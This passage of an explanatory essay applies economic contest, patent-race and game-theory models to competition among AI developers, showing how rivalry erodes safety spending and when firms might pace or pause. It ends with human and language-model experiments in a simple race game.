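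Suppose a developer's chance of winning equals its share of everything the developers spend, so that a developer responsible for a quarter of the spending has a one-in-four chance. This is the standard starting point in the survey by Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, which covers everything from lawsuits to elections. If the prize is worth V, one developer spends x and its rivals spend Y between them, the developer's expected profit is

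xV ÷ (x + Y) − x

An extra dollar of spending adds VY ÷ (x + Y)² to the expected prize. The developer keeps spending until that extra dollar brings back exactly a dollar. With n identical developers, Y is (n − 1) times x, and the equilibrium spending of each is

x = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

If three developers compete for a prize of $6 trillion, each spends $1.33 trillion, for a total of $4 trillion. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $2 trillion, so each expects a profit of about $0.67 trillion.

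The developers would do much better if each spent a tenth as much. Their chances of winning would be the same, and each would expect to gain $1.87 trillion. But at that level of spending, one more dollar would raise a developer's expected prize by $10, so each would spend more.

With more developers, each spends less but total spending rises. For the same prize, total spending would be $3 trillion with two developers and $5.4 trillion with ten.

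The result also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds. In the basic formula, a developer that spends four times as much as a rival has four times the rival's chance. If it had only twice the chance, each of the three developers would spend $667 billion instead of $1.33 trillion. If spending made no difference to the odds, nobody would spend anything, however large the prize.

*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys of laboratory experiments in which people often spend more than the formula predicts. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how a company's board would behave, but these experiments give no reason to expect real competitors to hold back.

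### When the spending is useful

In the formula, spending only affects who wins. That fits two companies hiring lawyers to fight over an existing patent. But AI developers' spending also produces models that people use, so the $4 trillion in the example would not all be waste. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value from those, such as research, that a government might want to subsidise. Gilbert, in a review of work on competition and innovation, reports that society earns a higher return on research than the companies that pay for it do.

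Developers spend more when their spending also increases the prize. Suppose each dollar spent adds 25 cents to the prize. In Corchón's more general version of the formula, each of the three developers then spends $1.78 trillion, and the prize grows from $6 trillion to $7.33 trillion. Each still expects to gain only $0.67 trillion, because the extra spending equals the increase in the prize. If the extra spending is worthwhile, it is because customers and others gain from it.

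Some duplication is useful, since several attempts are more likely to succeed than one. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* allows for this and finds that competing firms can still duplicate too much. Suppose a project to build AGI costs $1 trillion and has an even chance of success, independently of any other project, and that success is worth $6 trillion. A second project adds $1.5 trillion of expected value, which is more than it costs, but a third adds only $0.75 trillion. If all the projects have an equal chance of the prize, the fifth company to enter can still expect $1.16 trillion for its $1 trillion, so five companies enter when two would be best.

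This example assumes that the winner captures the full value of AGI. If society gained $20 trillion and the winner still got $6 trillion, four projects would be worth having, and five entrants would be only one too many. Whether rivalry leads to too much research therefore depends heavily on how much of the benefit goes to others.

### How a prize brings the date forward

The contest formula leaves out timing, which the patent race models of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz include. In these models, a firm's spending gives it some chance of making the discovery at any moment, so more spending also brings the discovery forward. If one firm working alone would need ten years on average, three such firms would need about three years and four months.

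A race to invent something benefits the people who want it by bringing it sooner. But a firm also speeds up to take the patent from a rival that would have delivered much the same thing soon afterwards. Because of this "business stealing", firms can hurry more than the earlier date is worth to society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms in a market may do research too fast while neglecting risky approaches. They also found that a monopolist may pay to innovate first just to keep a rival out, so a company can join a race to protect profits it already has.

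In both models, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm can build a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) drops this assumption. A follower with no way to jump ahead may then give up even when its chance of success is almost as good as the leader's, so a prize makes rivals hurry only if they think they can still win it.

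### Skimping on safety to finish first

A developer can also try to get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

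A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A commercial prize can create enmity just as hostility between governments can. A developer whose business would become worthless if a rival succeeded has an enmity of 1, and one whose business would keep half its value has an enmity of 0.5.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, the two effects balance when

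safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More rivals reduce safety because a team wins less often, so its own precautions matter to it in fewer cases. Greater enmity reduces safety because the team has more to gain by winning. A higher μ increases safety, since precautions cost little when ability largely decides who wins.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. At that value, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

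| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities adds to the danger because teams can tell when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak can expect little chance of winning without taking risks. When every team knows where the others stand, the most capable one cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up would not gain by cutting its own further to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, that means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a lead of 1 or more would let the leader take every precaution, so the danger is greatest when the top teams are closest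 in capability.

But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Sharing information can also make the race safer. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows the other's too.

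These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, and safety has no commercial value. In practice, a developer whose AI systems misbehave may lose customers, and some of the work that makes a system safer also makes it more useful. In those cases, a developer has less to gain by skimping on safety.

### Why firms may race for something that will probably hurt them

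In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed, so adding a firm leaves each one with a smaller budget.

When the same total spending is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its smaller budget into speed. Moving faster lets any firm reach AGI earlier, but it also gives a firm with rivals a better chance of beating them. In addition, a firm's own safety spending matters only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. Splitting up the industry therefore makes AGI arrive sooner and makes catastrophe more likely once it arrives.

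Beyond a critical market size, the firms in this model keep racing even though reaching AGI is on average bad for the firm that gets there. An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Three firms are equally likely to finish first, and the winner has a 40 percent chance of a $10 trillion profit and a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $10 trillion. The winner therefore loses $2 trillion on average. A firm that stays in the race expects to lose $4.67 trillion, but a firm that drops out expects to lose $6 trillion, because the other two keep racing and it has given up its chance of the profit. Each firm therefore stays in, although none would lose anything if all three dropped out.

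Bueno de Mesquita suggested to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that this pressure may help explain why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they want regulated. Even a selfish firm could want a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe reverses once the market passes the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because the firms then have enough for both speed and safety. Restricting access to chips could therefore slow a small group of developers but make a catastrophe more likely.

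In the three-firm example, doubling the cost of the catastrophe to $20 trillion doesn't weaken the incentive to stay in the race. A firm that stays now expects to lose $10.67 trillion and one that leaves expects to lose $12 trillion, so staying is still better by $1.33 trillion. This is the central point of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI.

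The one that deploys first pays a cost I. If the system is safe, which has probability q, this leader gets most of its value A and the follower gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both rivals' calculations and cancels out when either of them compares leading with following. Each prefers to go first once A is above

I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q)

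and D appears nowhere in that expression. But deployment is worth its full expected cost to the leader only if A is above

(I + (1 − q) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × q)

Suppose deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each rival $10 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. Each rival then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than $2 trillion, although deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than $12 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 trillion, the upper limit rises to $102 trillion while the lower limit stays at $2 trillion, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

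A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. In the same example, suppose it thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 trillion to the developer, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would go first even if AGI had no commercial value. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as versions of this reasoning, though if two rivals each believe their own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

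The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if someone will deploy now, and just as dangerously, whatever the other side does. If holding back would give the rival time or reason to be more careful, the size matters again. In the three-firm example, a firm whose two rivals had already stopped would get nothing if it stopped and lose $2 trillion on average if it continued, so it would stop too. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the loss from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of moving first, but replies that the model describes rivals who have not yet begun to race.

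### Gan's estimate of what the prize adds

Gan falls between these extremes, assuming that a developer's speed changes the danger and that the developer takes some account of it. Gan's model covers the final period before AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A more capable AI is more dangerous to use, and training the next one adds a separate danger. Safety knowledge accumulates with time and reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be, so a developer that arrives later is usually better prepared.

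Delay can therefore save hazard, and the model's main condition gives the point at which competing developers stop slowing down. Gan writes the hazard saved by a month's delay as V, but here it is h, because V already stands for the prize:

h = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A developer accepts another month of delay only if h is at least as large as the right-hand side. The symbols there have these meanings and values:

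| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate, the cost of waiting | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How much a month's head start improves the odds of the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the developers' businesses would be worth | 0.5 |

If one of three evenly matched developers finishes a month earlier, the value of its business rises by 0.25 percent because it doesn't have to wait and by another 2.5 percent because the head start improves its odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. Finishing earlier also adds to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three businesses, but the developer counts only the loss of its own, a third of the total. Delay is therefore worthwhile to it only if each month of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least three times 2.75, or about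 8.3, percentage points.

That total has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, which would apply even if the developers acted as one company. Another 0.50 percent is an externality, because each developer ignores the harm to the other two. The contest for the prize adds 7.5 percent. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint profit, one of them still gets the prize but speed no longer affects which one, so they accept delay whenever a month's delay saves at least 0.25 percent.

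For example, if the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, a one-month delay by all three developers at the 8.3 percent rate of saving lowers it to about 73 percent. In the model, that is roughly the largest reduction in risk the developers will give up to finish a month earlier.

The difference between the two thresholds has a very large effect on the pace:

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
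|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same three, with no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69-month pace nearly stops capability research. It looks so attractive to the developers partly because Gan's calculation leaves out their income from customers, so they lose only about 3 percent a year by waiting. A delay of more than four years would be much more expensive for a company with lenders to repay.

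### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing developers' choices differ from the common rule for two reasons, the contest for the prize and the externality. Gan measures the contest's importance by removing it and seeing how far the chance of catastrophe falls. In the main scenario, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved under the common rule.

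If Gan first removes the externality, by making each developer count all the harm its speed does to the others, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent. Then removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order affects how much each step lowers the chance, because the two forces multiply each other. Compared with a developer that counts all the harm, one that counts only a third gives three times as much weight, relative to that harm, to every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

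When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for a smaller share of the gap under either order.

| Contest's share of the gap in risk | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

With the lower figure, the externality accounts on average for more of the gap than the contest does. Removing the prize for speed would still help, but the developers' indifference to one another's losses would then be the larger problem.

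These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25 percent from another group's forecast of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also assumes that the racing developers put half their compute into capability research, which sets their speed, and then chooses the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore can't show that developers race at that speed, only how strong the contest would have to be if they did and the danger were that large.

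The contest doesn't have to be as strong when the danger is lower. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 20 percent, removing the contest first closes 58 percent of the gap, and at 15 percent it closes 35 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, no contest is needed, because discounting and the externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the right figure for the model is higher because the model assumes development at full speed. Someone who used the survey figures unchanged and accepted the rest of the model could conclude that developers would go this fast without any prize for the leader.

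The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making progress. If it made none, delay would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous systems, and developers in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes it best for developers to put half of their compute into capability research. With κ at its original value, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows.

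In the main scenario, each developer races harder when there are more developers. With two developers, each finds a month's delay worthwhile only if it averts a hazard of at least 5.0 percent. That threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three developers and 10.6 percent with four. The share of compute they put into capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent.

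This agrees with *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, although the set-ups differ. Gan gives every additional developer its own chips, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed supply. Gan's main scenario also assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total hazard stays the same as developers are added. If each new developer instead adds a full hazard of its own, each may choose to go more slowly as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

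### Whether being first pays

All these models assume that being first, or at least earlier, is worth a great deal. In Gan's main scenario, a developer with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, while a three-month lead gives it about 39 percent, not much better than one in three. If a head start is worth half as much, the developers put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, the period lasts 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Tan's result is just as sensitive to this assumption. If the follower gets 40 percent of AGI's value instead of nothing, AGI has to be worth $10 trillion, rather than $2 trillion, before the rivals rush to deploy it, and if the follower gets half, neither has any reason to go first.

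Leads in AI have lasted only a few months so far, according to the Center for a New American Security, and the prize is much smaller when a lead is short. A prize of $6 trillion is the present value of an extra $600 billion a year forever, at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the lead and the extra profit lasted only one year, the prize would be at most $600 billion, and three developers competing for it would each spend about $133 billion instead of $1.33 trillion.

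Customers can also leave a developer that falls behind, and the essay *Up the Stack* found that switching is easy. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before Anthropic or Google offered the public a comparable chatbot. That head start did not shut out rivals, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions. This is only one case, though, and the market was growing so fast that a latecomer could find new customers without taking many from OpenAI. Switching may also become harder if companies come to depend on AI agents that have learned how their staff work.

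Short leads make the prize smaller but don't necessarily end the race. A developer whose model is ahead for four months earns extra profit during that time, and has to produce another leading model to earn it again. Followers have good reason to keep going because they can expect to jump ahead. A lasting lead is worth much more, but followers might give up if they faced one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing overestimate what winning would bring. The matrix it uses to set out the case for racing is a prisoner's dilemma, much like the earlier table of two companies. The case weakens if the winner doesn't come to dominate its rivals.

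RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows as better AI spreads through the economy and the proceeds pay for still better AI, until rivals can no longer close the gap through policy or competition. Without that feedback, an early lead in AGI is temporary.

We can't tell from the past few years whether the next lead will be short or lasting. All the short leads on record began before AI could do most of the work of AI research, and the argument for a lasting lead is that a developer whose AI can do that work could use it to get further ahead. Nobody has an example of a lead that grew this way, and nobody has tested the conditions under which one might.

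A developer may spend heavily even if it doubts that a lead would last. If it sees a 10 percent chance that the prize is $6 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it is $600 billion, the expected prize is $1.14 trillion. Three developers with that view would each spend about $253 billion, nearly twice as much as if they were sure the lead would be temporary.

When developers disagree about the size of the prize, the ones who expect the most from leading stay at the front, whether or not they are right. If two of them expect the $6 trillion prize and a third expects $600 billion, the first two spend $1.5 trillion each. The first dollar the third spent would add only 20 cents to its expected winnings, so it does better to leave the contest and sell ordinary AI products.

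## When shared danger leads rivals to slow down

If a catastrophe would end every AI company's profits, all of them have a reason to be careful. In Tan's model that reason has no effect, because somebody will deploy a dangerous system whatever the other side does. But if a rival would stop too, even a company that cares only about profit may prefer to stop.

Hassabis and Amodei took roughly that position at Davos. Both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei warned of companies going "so fast that there's no guardrails". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments and rivals to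 impose restraint on the whole field.

These statements don't show that either company would stop. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, but it would speed up again once the others did. Restraint can last only if each company still wants to go slowly when its rivals do.

### How much trust restraint requires

In the earlier game between two companies, when the danger costs each company 3 units, a company gets 6 if both go slowly, 3 if both go fast, 5 if it alone goes fast and 1 if it alone goes slowly. It should therefore go slowly only if it sees more than a two-in-three chance that its rival will too.

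Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions that make cooperation between AI developers more likely. One is trust. The others concern what the developers stand to gain or lose:

- They gain more if they all cooperate.
- A developer loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A developer gains less by breaking ranks while the others cooperate.
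- They lose more if nobody cooperates.

In the example, changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in favor of going slowly lowers the required chance from two in three to one in two. For instance, if a company that goes slowly alone gets 2 instead of 1, it can take the risk on an even chance that its rival will go slowly too.

### When a firm would rather stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh replace this single choice with development over time. Two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Better technology raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

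Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and the firm earns $10 billion a year, which is worth $100 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. Each further year of development would permanently raise its profit by 10 percent, so a month of development adds about $0.83 billion to the firm's value. If the hazard is 4 percent a year, the expected loss from that month is about $0.33 billion, and the firm continues. If the hazard is 15 percent, the expected loss is $1.25 billion, and the firm stops. The firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit is greater than the hazard. The size of the business makes no difference, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of it.

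If the rival is still developing, a firm that stops at a hazard of 15 percent gives up the 10 percent gain without ending the danger. It therefore wants to stop if and only if its rival will stop too. When each firm can see immediately what the other does, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too, because the hazard exceeds the gain for a firm developing alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case no equilibrium takes development past the point where the hazard equals the gain.

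Even so, the firms may go further than either would like. Suppose a year of progress by the rival reduces a firm's profit by 7 percent. If both keep developing, each firm's profit grows by only about 3 percent a year, which doesn't make up for a hazard of 4 percent. Both would be better off if both stopped, but if only one stopped, the other would still gain 10 percent by continuing, so neither stops until the hazard reaches 10 percent.

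Competition for customers makes firms stop later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms that always split the market evenly stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit of time. If a better product also wins customers from the rival, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8, which takes more than three times as long.

A bigger market, however, can make firms stop sooner. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers the cost of making a product. If the most any customer would pay is five times the initial cost, the firms keep developing until they have cut that cost by 40 to 44 percent. If it is nine times the initial cost, they stop at once, because they already earn so much on each sale that a lower cost would add proportionally little. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a bigger market leads to more racing because the firms have yet to win it, whereas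 Fudenberg and Koh's firms already have profits to lose.

The rule changes if the danger remains after development stops, for example because the systems already in use stay dangerous. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a firm that faces a hazard of 5 percent, rising by 2 points for each year of development, loses about 13 percent of its value by developing for another year. It stops because that loss exceeds the 10 percent gain. If the hazard is already 15 percent and rising at the same rate, the loss is only 8 percent and the firm continues, because the higher hazard already makes its future profits less likely.

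### Noticing that a rival has stopped, and trusting it to

News of a stop may take time to reach the other firm. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. In the example with a 15 percent hazard, this requires an average delay of more than 12 years. Shorter delays still prolong development, because each firm would rather be the second to stop.

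Doubt about the rival's intentions is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh allow for the chance that a firm will never stop, however great the danger. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 45 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same profits and hazard as before, a firm is worth $100 billion if both stop today, $45 billion if both race forever, and $31 billion if it stops and its rival never does. The table gives the average value of four plans, in billions of dollars, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

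| Average time to notice a stop | Stop today, as both firms expect | Continue until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first, while the rival races | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 62.2 | 61.0 | 38.6 | 45.5 |
| 5 years | 62.2 | 63.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| 2 years | 62.2 | 66.5 | 50.1 | 45.5 |

If detection takes ten years, a firm loses so much by waiting for proof that it does slightly better to stop on the expected date. Both firms stopping is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both racing. If detection takes five years, waiting for proof is better. Each firm would wait for the other, and stopping first is still worth less than racing, so the only equilibrium is for both to race until disaster strikes.

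Faster detection has made matters worse at this point, but shortening detection further, to two years, helps. A rival that is willing to stop will then follow soon enough to make stopping first better than racing forever. Even so, two firms that are both willing to stop could still race forever, with a probability of up to 39 percent.

The delays are long because the example's invented gains and hazards build up over years. If everything in it, including discounting, happened twelve times as fast, the same pattern would appear at ten, five and two months.

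### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

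The firms can now change speed, pause and resume whenever they like. AI is safe below a capability threshold, which safety research raises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which continues even during a pause until safety research catches up. Two equally capable firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

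Suppose that a year at top speed raises a firm's profit by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 7 percent, and that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. For simplicity, the hazard is the same however far above the threshold they go. Racing and pacing are then equilibria in these ranges:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Racing only |
| 1.5% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
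| Above 5% | Pacing only |

The 1.5 percent is the yearly profit growth the firms give up by pacing together, since their profits would grow by 3 percent a year at top speed and by half that at the slower pace. If the hazard is below 1.5 percent, racing forever is worth more to a firm than pacing forever, even if its rival holds back.

A leader that holds its technology at the threshold while its rival catches up gives up 5 percent growth, half of the 10 percent it could have had on its own. If the hazard is greater than 5 percent, holding back is worthwhile even if the rival never slows down, so both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium.

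Between the two figures, both firms prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two level firms are worth 16 percent more if they both pace than if they both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival races, it is worth about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. The threat of a race can keep both firms pacing if each will race forever once either stops pacing. The threat works because it is believable, which it would not be if the hazard were so high that a firm preferred to slow down alone.

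Pacing may also come too late. In the example, at a hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about four years and four months. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because a pause would expose them to the hazard for years while their profits stayed flat. At a hazard of 10 percent, they would wait for up to ten years.

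Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms have to give up less growth to stay safe. If safety research moves at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of half, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.6 percent, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 2 percent. When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, firms with a lower discount rate are more willing to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers later in a race. But if the hazard rises linearly from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

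Developers often have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can use that time to race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't overcome by racing later. In the example, pacing can last at a hazard of 2 percent only if the delay is no longer than about 21 months. At 3 percent the limit is about six years, and above 5 percent pacing can last whatever the delay. Revealing internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company, would therefore allow pacing at lower levels of danger. This version assumes that hidden models are harmless until deployment, so it leaves out accidents and theft inside a developer's own data centres.

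### What the two-firm models leave out

Both papers are about two firms, and a larger group would usually need more trust to stop. If each of three rivals is 90 percent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is only 73 percent. When every stop is visible immediately, however, Fudenberg and Koh's argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops expects the next to follow. But they also suspect that one firm's exit could encourage the rest to continue, since if several firms near the frontier create more danger than one, each exit makes continuing safer for the others.

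The firms in these models agree about the hazard, but real developers do not. Suppose further development offers a gain of 10 percent, and one firm puts the hazard at 15 percent while the other puts it at 4 percent. The less worried firm continues whatever its rival does, so the more worried one has no reason to stop. In the trust model, the less worried firm would look just like the type that never stops, although its choice is sensible given its beliefs. Evidence that brought the two estimates together might encourage restraint more than detecting a stop faster would. But it would have to raise the lower estimate above 10 percent, since two firms that agreed on 4 percent would both continue.

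The firms in these models also treat the hazard only as a threat to their own profits. A firm that follows the rule will accept an 8 percent yearly chance of catastrophe in return for 10 percent more profit, even if the catastrophe would kill people who have never used its products. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took these wider losses into account. The models also leave out customers' gains from faster progress, so the firms could stop too late or too early for everyone else.

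### Experiments with people and language models

A few researchers have tested how people behave in a simple race, though no experiment can recreate the choices of a company with billions of dollars at stake. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished the game. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

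Unsafe choices also brought a risk of losing everything. A player who chose unsafe development in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied.

These rules strongly reward a little risk-taking. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safely get 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize and gets about 99 units on average, even if the maximum risk is 90 percent.

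People chose unsafe development in 56 percent of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a maximum risk of 90 percent would lead to safer choices than one of 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict behavior either. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which did differ from the other two. Most of their statistics suggest that this group took more risks, though one of their captions gives the opposite direction.

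The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what a rival does. However, Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and it doesn't prove that one choice caused the next.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, those further ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, but the result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. The game's rules may also explain the result without any fear of falling behind. Only players who win or tie face the penalty, so a player who expects to lose can take risks freely.

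In the experiment, an unsafe choice never put the other player's earnings at risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a catastrophe ruins both firms. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival's speed, but not whether a shared danger would make them stop.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and collected 60 records of play for each. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done.

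Small changes in the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game itself did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main group, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A plausible series of choices is therefore poor evidence that a model has weighed the risks, and even weaker evidence that a company's board would choose the same way.

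Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. But adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so we can't tell from these races whether more competitors make restraint harder.

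## Whether what pays for developers is good for everyone

A developer that sets its pace by its own profit leaves out most of the consequences, because customers, rivals, workers and bystanders also gain or lose from its decision. Ignoring some of these effects leads developers to do too little, while ignoring others leads them to do too much or go too fast.

### Who else gains and loses

Developers invest too little when other people get the value of what they make. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers. If AI followed that pattern and created $10 trillion of value a year, its developers would get $220 billion. If creating that value cost them $300 billion a year, they would turn the project down, even though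 it would be worth 33 times its cost.

The 2.2 percent is an average for a whole economy, in which competitors could usually copy a good idea. A company that was the only seller of advanced AI could keep a much larger share.

The other effects work in the opposite direction.

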